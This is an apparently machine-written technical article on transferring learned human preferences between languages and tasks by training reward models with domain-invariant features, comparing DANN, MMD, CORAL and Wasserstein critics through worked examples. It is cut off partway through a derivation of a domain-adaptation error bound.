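# Domain-invariant representations for transferring learned human preferences between tasks and languages

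## Reward models and the shortage of preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people like the response. Developers of language models use these scores to train chatbots to give helpful, polite or safe answers when nobody can write down a rule for what a good answer is. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most of these comparisons are in English, and most concern short, everyday requests, so researchers have looked for ways to transfer what a reward model has learned from one language or task to another. One way is to train the network so that its internal representations of texts have the same statistical distribution in both languages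 or tasks. Such representations are called domain-invariant.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and computes a vector for each of them, typically thousands of numbers long. An output layer then turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. To get a reward model, engineers remove that output layer and attach a scalar head, usually a single list of weights, in its place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, in this way. If $h(x,y)$ is the vector that the network computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ is the list of weights in the head, the score is

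$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

The vector $h(x,y)$ is the representation. The head computes the score from this vector alone, so two responses with the same representation get the same score even if their wording differs.

People supply comparisons and the network has to produce numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength $p$, and the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows, writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the score difference alone. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

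$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the response that the labeller preferred scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 = 0.20$. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $\sigma - 1$, which is $-0.18$ when the scores match the labeller's choice and $-0.82$ when they do not. The misordered pair therefore produces a correction to the weights that is more than four times as large.

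The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a separate constant for each prompt doesn't change the loss either. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether a 2.0 on one prompt is as good as a 2.0 on another. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero. This makes transfer somewhat easier, because in a new language the reward model only has to order the responses to each prompt correctly, not get the level of their scores right.

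Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation tends to find responses that score well without being good. Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Both methods favour high scores, so both also favour bad answers that the reward model scores too highly. A reward model that ranks Thai answers poorly will therefore make a Thai chatbot give more of the bad answers it overrates.

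### Why labels are scarce

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the price of one at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and gives about half a million dollars as an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor. The cost also recurs, because labels work best when they compare outputs of the model being trained or a close relative of it, and they become less useful as the model changes. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) write in *Reuse Your Rewards* that a team that wants to serve a new language also needs fresh human judgments in that language, and ideally has to collect them again from time to time. Unlabeled text in the language may be easy to find, though.

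More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was English. One of the broadest recent collections has about 140,000 votes in 126 languages from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. But *mR3* (2025), which uses the collection to train multilingual reward models, reports that it is 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese. The other 122 languages share about a quarter of the votes, an average of roughly 300 each, and the split is surely uneven. HelpSteer3, a dataset from Nvidia, has about 40,000 human-annotated pairs in 13 languages.

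Smaller projects have responded to the shortage in different ways. *CAPO* (2025) notes that none of the multilingual preference datasets in the earlier work it cites had been public, and builds its own from translation data. Professional corrections of machine translations already exist, so the corrected version can serve as the preferred response and the raw machine output as the rejected one. These pairs reflect real human judgments, but about the correctness and fluency of translations, not about, say, whether medical advice is sound. *IndoPref* (2025) collected human comparisons for Indonesian, and lists the small number of annotators as its first limitation.

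Preference labels are also scarce for complex tasks, not only for some languages. Wu and Choudhury (2025) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* that people can rate a summary of an article much more easily than a full-length article, and that more complex tasks require more human expertise and time. Comparing two proofs, for example, requires someone who can follow both. According to Lambert, buyers have to book labelling for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, because the vendors have few people who can do it.

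Even where labels exist, they are noisy, which affects how to interpret a reward model's accuracy. The labellers that Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A reward model that matches individual human choices 70% of the time may therefore be close to as good as the labels allow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of this noise to the nature of preference labels, which are judgments that people make under instructions, under time pressure and in a cultural context, and on which reasonable people may disagree.

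Another language model can do the comparing, which Lambert estimates costs less than a cent per judgment, but that model must itself be reliable in the new language or task. Because that reliability is in doubt, researchers built M-RewardBench, a test set with prompts and responses translated into 23 languages other than English. *CroCo* (2026) describes the benchmark as measuring how far reward model quality drops outside English, though the recent reward model and judge that it checked did better than the benchmark's original baselines. The shortage is therefore one of human labels, and its severity depends on how well existing models already transfer.

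### The transfer problem

The setting that concerns domain-invariant representations has two domains. In the source domain there are labelled comparisons:

$$\mathcal{D}_S = \{(x, y^+, y^-)\}.$$

In the target domain there is text, prompts with responses, and no word on which responses anyone prefers:

$$\mathcal{D}_T = \{(x, y)\}.$$

A domain can be a language, a task or a style of writing. The source might be English forum questions with votes, and the target might be Korean questions without votes. Or the source might be short arguments graded by teachers, and the target might be full essays without grades. Target text is usually easy to get, because users supply the prompts and a language model can write the responses. The aim is to train a reward model that ranks target responses as people in the target domain would. Researchers still need some target labels to check this, but they use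 them only for the final test. The baseline to beat is the source-only model, which trains on $\mathcal{D}_S$ and ignores $\mathcal{D}_T$.

How hard this is depends on what differs between the domains. Let $v$ denote an input, which is a prompt together with a response, and let $q$ denote its label, good or bad. Comparisons are relative, so "good" here means that the response would usually be preferred to the alternatives. Researchers in domain adaptation distinguish three kinds of difference.

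Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(v)$ changes but the rule from input to label, $P(q \mid v)$, stays the same. For example, a reply in English that tells a tenant to photograph every room before handing back the keys shares almost no characters with the same reply in Korean, but if people find the advice useful in one language, they presumably find it useful in the other. If so, English labels are valid evidence about Korean answers, but a network trained on English text may still not learn to apply the rule to Korean text.

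Label shift means that the proportions of good and bad answers, $P(q)$, differ between domains, while good answers look the same in both domains, and so do bad ones. Comparison data can easily produce this shift by accident. Every labelled pair contributes one preferred and one rejected response, so the source set is split evenly, but the target set need not be. If a strong recent model wrote the target responses, nine in ten of them may be good.

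Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(q \mid v)$. In an example Lambert uses to illustrate style, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress first, then gives much the same advice more gently. A community that values bluntness would choose the brisk reply and one that values tact would choose the gentle one, so the same texts would get opposite labels. Unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain would not reveal this, however many there were, because only the labels differ.

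Real domains mix all three. A Korean advice forum differs from an English one in language, probably in the share of good answers, and perhaps in what readers consider rude.

### The central hypothesis

Any attempt to transfer preferences without target labels assumes that "human preferences convey domain-agnostic concepts", which Wu and Choudhury call the key insight behind DIAL, their method for training a domain-invariant reward model. Someone who prefers one English answer to another does so because it is clearer, more accurate or kinder, and these qualities are not specific to English. If a reward model learns those concepts rather than the English phrases that happen to go with them, its scores should carry over to other languages.

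This bundles together two claims that can come apart. One is about people: those in the target domain judge by the same standards as those in the source domain. The other is about the network: it computes representations in which the shared standards show up in the same way in both domains. For a linear head the claim about the network has a concrete meaning. The score difference within a pair is

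$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = w \cdot \big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big),$$

so the weights $w$, learned from English pairs, must also come out positive on Korean ones. The direction that separates better from worse in English has to do so in Korean as well.

Wu and colleagues make two assumptions to explain why an English reward model might work for Spanish. The first, about people, is that a good English answer remains good after translation. The second, about the network, is that it understands both languages, which they expect pretraining on multilingual text to provide. They consider the first assumption mild, but allow in a footnote that people may judge differently across languages where culture matters more. Wu and Choudhury go further in their theoretical analysis by assuming that a single true reward function governs both domains. This takes the claim about people as given, so they only have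 to establish the claim about the network.

Ouyang and colleagues provide some early evidence on the claim about people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on labellers in the training data. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But these labellers were contractors who worked from the same instructions on mostly English text, and the researchers caution that their models reflect the preferences of a specific group, mainly the labellers and themselves, not human values at large. It would be a stretch to treat the result as evidence about transfer between two language communities, let alone from grading paragraphs to grading proofs.

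The two claims also call for different remedies. If people in the target domain have other standards, someone has to collect their preferences, and a better training method can't replace that. If the standards are shared but the network fails to represent Korean answers the way it represents English ones, unlabelled Korean text is useful because it shows where the network places Korean answers and how far they are from the English ones. Both failures look the same from the outside, since the reward model misorders target pairs in either case. Both are also conditional shift, meaning that the same vector $h$ goes with different labels in the two domains, either because people disagree or because the network has put a good Korean answer where the bad English ones lie.

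## What invariant features are and how training enforces them

Domain-invariant training uses unlabelled target text to correct where the network places target responses in feature space. While the network learns to rank the labelled source pairs, a second term in the loss pushes the feature vectors of the two domains towards the same distribution. If this works, the head, which is trained only on source labels, only has to score features in regions where it had labelled examples. This second term requires an exact definition of invariance and a way to estimate from samples how far the network is from it.

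### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

Let $P_S(h)$ be the distribution of the feature vectors that the network computes from source prompts and responses, and let $P_T(h)$ be the corresponding distribution for the target. The features are marginally invariant if

$$P_S(h) = P_T(h),$$

which means that any region of the feature space holds the same share of the examples in both domains. The definition doesn't mention labels, so unlabelled text is enough to check it. This is usually what researchers mean by "domain-invariant".

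Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define a stricter property that does involve labels. With $q$ again standing for good or bad, they require

$$P_S(h \mid q) = P_T(h \mid q) \quad \text{for each } q.$$

The features of good target answers must have the same distribution as those of good source answers, and the same must hold for bad answers. This condition is called generalized label shift or, more plainly, class-conditional invariance.

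Neither property implies the other. Suppose the representation is a single number, which the head uses as the score, and half the answers in each language are good. The network places bad English answers at 0 and good ones at 1, but does the reverse for Korean. Each language then has half its answers at each point, so marginal invariance is perfect, but the reward model ranks every Korean pair backwards. Now suppose the network places Korean answers the same way as English ones, but nine in ten Korean answers are good. The average feature is then 0.9 in Korean and 0.5 in English, so marginal invariance fails even though the reward model ranks every Korean pair correctly. Training for marginal invariance would push this network away from a correct solution.

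Class-conditional invariance is the more useful property, but as Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out, nobody can directly align good answers in the source with good answers in the target when the target has no labels. The methods below therefore all aim for marginal invariance, and their users hope that this will also align the good answers.

Even class-conditional invariance only matches the distributions of individual responses, while a reward model has to order two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model scores good answers 1 and 3 and bad answers 0 and 2. If the source pairs are (1, 0) and (3, 2), with the good answer first, the model orders both correctly. If the target pairs are (1, 2) and (3, 0), the good and bad answers have the same distributions as in the source, but the model gets the first pair wrong.

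### Why invariance needs a preference loss

Perfect invariance is easy to achieve, but it does not by itself make features useful. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) shows this with a network that maps every input to the same vector $c$. The feature distributions of the two domains are then identical, and class-conditional invariance also holds. But a reward model using these features gives every response the same score, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair.

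The cure is to keep the preference loss on the source pairs and add the distance between the domains to it. Writing $\theta$ for the weights of the language model, $w$ for the head and $\Delta$ for the distance, training solves

$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta, w) + \lambda \, \Delta(P_S, P_T).$$

The constant map has a preference loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ and a distance of zero, so its total loss is 0.69 for any $\lambda$. Another network has a lower total only if it reduces the preference loss by more than the distance term adds. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the source-only model, while a very large $\lambda$ makes it hard to find a network with a lower total than the constant map. But the preference loss doesn't penalize the network that swaps good and bad Korean answers, because it uses no Korean labels.

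We still have to choose the distance $\Delta$, and a small example helps compare the options. Let the features again be single numbers, with one source pair at 0 (rejected) and 1 (preferred), and two unlabeled target responses at 3 and 4. Training can change the network so that the target points move towards the source points. For each method, we check whether the slope of its distance moves them in that direction.

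### A domain classifier with gradient reversal

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, judged the distance by how well a second network can tell the domains apart. Their design, known as DANN, has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. In a reward model the first two would be the language model and the reward head. The domain classifier reads the same feature vector as the head and outputs the probability $c(h)$ that the text comes from the target. Its labels cost nothing, since engineers know which dataset each text came from. Up to a constant factor, its loss is

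$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\ln(1 - c(h))\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ln c(h)\big].$$

The classifier's weights, $\phi$, change to lower this loss. The language model's weights change to lower the preference loss and to raise the domain loss, so that the features carry less and less information about where a text came from. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

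$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta}\right), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu\lambda \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \phi},$$

and the reward head follows the preference loss as usual. Apart from the minus sign inside the first bracket, this is ordinary training with two losses. With a plus sign there, the network would learn features that make the domains easier to tell apart.

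*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes the derivative of the loss at the output and passes it back layer by layer. The gradient reversal layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the derivative by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. The classifier therefore gets the normal correction and the extractor gets the reversed one, so a standard optimiser can train the whole network in a single pass.

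Training is at equilibrium when the classifier can do no better than chance. For fixed features the best possible classifier outputs

$$c^*(h) = \frac{P_T(h)}{P_S(h) + P_T(h)},$$

which is one half everywhere if the two distributions are equal. Its accuracy is then 50% and its loss is $\ln 2$. In general, as a derivation in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows up to constants, the best classifier's loss is

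$$\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{dom}} = \ln 2 - \mathrm{JS}(P_S, P_T), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, M).$$

Here $M$ is the even mixture of the two distributions, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average of $\ln(P/M)$ over samples from $P$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions that don't overlap. Raising the loss of a perfectly trained classifier therefore amounts to lowering this divergence between the domains.

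Chance accuracy is evidence of invariance only if the classifier is good enough to detect a difference between the domains. Ganin and colleagues require it to be at least as expressive as the label predictor. To check the result, they trained fresh classifiers on half of the finished features, measured the error rate $\epsilon$ on the other half, and reported the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance, $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the fresh classifiers are at chance and 2 when they separate the domains perfectly. This tests invariance better than the accuracy of the original classifier, which may be low only because that classifier has not adapted to the features as they changed during training.

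In the small example, any threshold between 1 and 3 separates the source points from the target points, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69. It stays at 0.69 if the target points move to 2 and 3. The slope is therefore zero, which gives the network no direction to adjust in.

In practice the classifier is never perfect, so the domain loss still has some slope, but the slope shrinks as the classifier improves. Let the classifier be $c(h) = \sigma(k(h - 2))$, a smooth step at 2 that steepens as $k$ grows. Leaving out the averaging factor, the derivative of the domain loss at the target point 3 has size $k(1 - c(3))$, which is 0.27 for $k = 1$, 0.03 for $k = 5$ and 0.0005 for $k = 10$. On separable data, training keeps raising $k$. The point at 4 has to move at least as far as the point at 3, but at $k = 5$ its derivative is only 0.0002.

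Ganin and colleagues knew of this problem from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images by training against a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. They note that the remedy used in GANs, giving the extractor a different loss from the classifier's, also applies here. In the example, we can train the extractor to lower $-\ln(1 - c(h))$ on target points, as if they were source points. The derivative at $h = 3$ then has size $k \cdot c(3)$, about 5 for $k = 5$ and 10 for $k = 10$. It no longer vanishes, but its size now depends on how steep the classifier is and is a poor measure of how far apart the domains are.

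### Matching statistics without an adversary

A second family of methods needs no extra network, because it compares summary statistics of the two sets of features directly. The best known is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2007 as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two vectors are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula as

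$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent source features and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent target features. The first and last terms are the average similarity within each domain, and the middle one is the average similarity across them. If the domains have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the sum is zero. During training, the averages run over the examples in the current batch.

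A common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2 / 2s^2)$, where the user chooses the width $s$. For the example with $s = 1$, the average similarity within each domain is 0.803 (counting each point's similarity to itself) and the average across domains is 0.039, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.803 + 0.803 - 0.079 = 1.53$. If the target points move to 2 and 3, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls to 1.16, and at 1 and 2 it is 0.43. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it decreases at every step as the target points approach the source points.

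How fast $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls depends on the kernel width $s$. At the starting position, its slope is 0.17 for $s = 1$ but only 0.0013 for $s = 0.5$. With a narrow kernel, all distant points are equally dissimilar, so MMD can saturate much as the domain classifier does. A common rule sets $s$ to the median distance between all pairs of points, which is 2.5 here and gives a slope of 0.44. Another option is to use many widths at once. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) introduced this multi-kernel MMD to deep image networks and applied it to the last three layers, on the reasoning that early layers compute general features and late layers compute task-specific ones.

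The choice of kernel also determines what MMD can detect. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), Gaussian kernels are characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, but linear kernels are not. With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = a \cdot b$, MMD is the distance between the two averages. This distance is 3 in the example and shrinks steadily as the target points approach, so its slope is well suited to training. But target points at $-1$ and 2 would count as perfectly aligned with the source points, because both sets average 0.5.

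Covariance matching works with a different statistic. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise the difference between the covariance matrices of the two domains, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For feature vectors of length $d$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The name stands for correlation alignment. On image classification, Sun and Saenko found that training on source labels alone drove the domains apart. The distance ended up at least 100 times larger than when the CORAL loss was part of training. So the penalty has work to do even if the two domains start out close together. They chose its weight so that the penalty and the classification loss were about equal at the end.

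The CORAL loss can't detect a shift of a whole domain, because covariances are computed after subtracting the average. In the small example, both domains have a variance of 0.5, so the loss is zero even though the points are 3 apart. Aligning the averages would detect this gap, although Sun and Saenko call their loss more powerful than an earlier method that aligned only averages. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the loss also ignores everything beyond second-order statistics.

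The first of these blind spots may matter less for a reward model than for a classifier. A classifier that splits good from bad at 0.5 would label both target responses good. A reward model with a linear head scores both 3 too high, but it still ranks 4 above 3 because only the difference between scores matters. If that order is right, the source-only model's ranking needed no correction. Adding the same vector to every target feature never changes a ranking under a linear head, so part of what the other distances penalise is harmless for preferences.

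### A Wasserstein critic

If the two distributions are piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the grains must move to turn the first pile into the second. In the example, the distance is 3, because the best one can do is an average of 3, by moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 4. If the target points move to 2 and 3, the distance falls to 2, and it keeps falling by the same amount as the gap until the sets coincide.

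The table follows all the distances as the target points approach the source points at 0 and 1.

| Target points | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | MMD² ($s = 1$) | CORAL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence drops when one target point lands exactly on a source point, then jumps back to its maximum, because at shifts of 0.5 and 1.5 the points interleave without coinciding. Smooth distributions don't produce these jumps, but the divergence still has a flat stretch. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows this for two bell curves sliding apart, where the divergence levels off near $\ln 2$ while the Wasserstein distance stays equal to the shift.

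Such a lack of overlap is probably common in large networks, because feature vectors with thousands of entries leave plenty of room for English and Korean texts to lie on separate surfaces. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) considers distributions that lie on low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space. Its simplest case is two parallel lines in a plane, a distance $|\theta|$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions on these lines is $|\theta|$, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\ln 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero.

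Finding the cheapest way to move thousands of high-dimensional points is slow, so in practice researchers use an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual:

$$W_1(P_S, P_T) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{S}[f(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[f(h)].$$

The goal is now to find the function $f$ that maximizes the gap between its average on source features and its average on target features. The condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ requires $f$ to be 1-Lipschitz, which means that $|f(a) - f(b)|$ may not exceed the distance between $a$ and $b$. Without this condition the gap would have no maximum, since multiplying $f$ by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000. In the example, the best function is $f(h) = -h$, which averages $-0.5$ on the source and $-3.5$ on the target, so the gap is 3.

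MMD, as *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it, is also the largest gap in averages that a function can achieve, but the functions come from a family defined by the kernel. The largest gap in that family has a closed formula, so MMD needs no second network. For 1-Lipschitz functions, no such formula is known in many dimensions, so a neural network, the critic, has to approximate the best $f$.

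The method that brought this into domain adaptation is Wasserstein distance guided representation learning (WDGRL). Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, trained a critic $f_\phi$ on the features to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} f_\phi(h_i^S) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j} f_\phi(h_j^T).$$

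The second term enforces the Lipschitz condition. Arjovsky and colleagues had done this by clipping every weight of the critic to a small interval such as $[-0.01, 0.01]$ after each update, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. With wide limits the critic takes long to train, and with narrow ones the gradients can vanish. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which Shen and colleagues adopted:

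$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}} = \big(\|\nabla_{\hat h} f_\phi(\hat h)\|_2 - 1\big)^2.$$

It pushes the critic's gradient norm towards 1 at the points $\hat h$, which are the source features, the target features and random points on the straight lines between them.

The penalty is a soft constraint, so the critic's slope can exceed 1. In the example, a linear critic $f(h) = -ah$ has a gap of $3a$ and a penalty of $(a-1)^2$. With the usual weight $\gamma = 10$, the critic maximises $3a - 10(a-1)^2$, which peaks at $a = 1.15$. The estimated distance is then 3.45 instead of 3. This error does little harm, because the slope still has the right sign and nearly the right size.

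Training alternates between the critic and the rest of the network:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and compute their features.
2. Hold the feature extractor fixed and update the critic several times, five in WDGRL, to raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}} - \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{grad}}$.
3. Hold the critic fixed and update the head to lower the loss on the source labels, and the extractor to lower that loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{wd}}$. The gradient penalty plays no part here, since it exists only to keep the critic valid.
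4. Repeat with a new batch.

The critic $f(h) = -h$ has a slope of size 1 at the target points 3 and 4, and the size would still be 1 if the target were at 300. Training the critic better doesn't remove this slope, so Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training it as fully as possible. A domain classifier trained that far would stop providing a gradient. Wu and Choudhury use this kind of critic in DIAL, with the preference loss in place of the classification loss.

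The example also shows a limit of the Wasserstein distance. Moving 0 to 4 and 1 to 3 takes an average distance of $(4 + 2)/2 = 3$, the same as moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, so the distance does not depend on whether the rejected source answer is matched with the lower or the higher target answer. The gradient from the linear critic keeps the target points in order because it moves both at the same speed, but this is a simple case. In a real network, shared weights prevent the points from moving independently.

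### Cost, stability and accuracy

All of these methods have to run the language model on target texts as well as source texts, which is likely to take most of the computation when the reward model is large. MMD and CORAL add only some arithmetic on the features, and DANN adds a small classifier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that WDGRL takes more time than DANN because it updates the critic repeatedly. However, the features stay the same during those updates, so a reward model needs to compute them only once per batch.

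MMD and CORAL are also the easiest to train, since every part of the network is trained to lower the same loss. DANN and WDGRL train two networks with opposing objectives, and the result depends on keeping their progress balanced. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through, so that noise from the untrained domain classifier would not disturb the features. WDGRL is in principle less sensitive to this balance, because making its critic stronger improves the critic's gradient.

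Several methods rely on statistics that are hard to estimate when feature vectors are large. A batch of 32 examples yields a covariance matrix of rank 31 at most, which is a poor estimate if the features have thousands of entries. Shen and colleagues suspect that CORAL needs large samples for a similar reason. Their own guarantee that a sample gives the right Wasserstein distance to within $\varepsilon$ requires a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 2,000 features this is more than $2^{2002}$, so the guarantee is useless in practice, and a critic's estimate is best treated as the largest gap that this particular critic could detect. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) relays the argument that a single domain classifier is also limited, because it aligns the domains as wholes without accounting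 for the separate clusters inside them, such as good and bad answers.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on product reviews, images, email spam and newsgroup posts. The numbers are percent accuracy on the target domain, averaged over the transfers in each dataset.

| Data | Source-only | DANN | MMD | CORAL | WDGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 77.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
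| Office-Caltech images | 85.4 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.7 |
| Email spam | 75.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| Newsgroups | 83.4 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 95.8 |

WDGRL comes first each time, but on reviews it beats the much simpler CORAL by less than 0.3 points, and the order of the other three methods changes from dataset to dataset. DANN improves on the source-only model everywhere, so its gradients evidently didn't vanish. Shen and colleagues had to construct artificial data to show a case where DANN fails and WDGRL works, and they admit that such cases are hard to produce. The classifiers were small networks with one or two hidden layers, and no dataset involved preferences.

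The gains may be inflated, because Shen and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the best result, presumably the best on target data. That selection isn't possible without target labels. Ganin and colleagues chose their settings without them. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label the target, trained a second classifier on those labels, and kept the settings for which the second classifier did best on the source. On the same Amazon reviews, DANN then averaged 76.3% and the same network without adaptation averaged 76.1%. A significance test across the twelve transfers still favoured DANN, with a probability of 0.87, but the gain of 0.2 points is much smaller than the 2.9 points in the table.

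Ganin and colleagues also report a case where less invariant features transferred better. They replaced the raw word counts with features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns from unlabelled text by reconstructing documents from corrupted copies. This raised the unadapted network's average accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, even though the domains were easier to tell apart in the new features. Adding DANN made the domains harder to tell apart again and raised the average to 81.3%, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from the autoencoder features.

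## Does matching the features guarantee that preferences transfer?

Matching the features does not guarantee that preferences transfer. The argument for domain-invariant training is that a reward model should rank target pairs well if it ranks source pairs well and its features have the same distribution in both domains. Engineers can check both conditions without target labels, the first on held-out source pairs and the second with a critic or a fresh domain classifier. But the network in the previous section that swaps good and bad Korean answers meets both conditions and gets every Korean pair wrong.

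The argument also assumes that a given feature vector corresponds to the same preference in both domains, which unlabelled text can't confirm. Domain adaptation researchers have worked out how much error in the target domain results when this assumption fails. They have also shown that training for invariance can make it fail where it initially held.

### The term that needs target labels

The standard result is about classification, so for now let a predictor $g$ read the features of a single response and call it good or bad. Write $\epsilon_S(g)$ and $\epsilon_T(g)$ for the shares of source and target responses that it gets wrong. The bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give, without the correction for a finite sample, it reads

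$$\epsilon_T(g) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(g) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S, P_T) + \epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \min_{g' \in \mathcal H}\big[\epsilon_S(g') + \epsilon_T(g')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of predictors we consider, for example all linear heads. Any two predictors in $\mathcal H$ disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples. The middle term is the largest difference between those two fractions over all such pairs. Computing it requires no labels, and it is zero when the features are marginally invariant. The last term, $\epsilon^*$, is the ideal joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single predictor on these features can reach.

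The derivation takes three steps. Let $g^*$ be the predictor that reaches the minimum.

1. If $g$ gets a target response wrong, then either $g^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree about it. So $\epsilon_T(g)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(g^*)$ plus the rate at which $g$ and $g^*$ disagree in the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by no more than the middle term.
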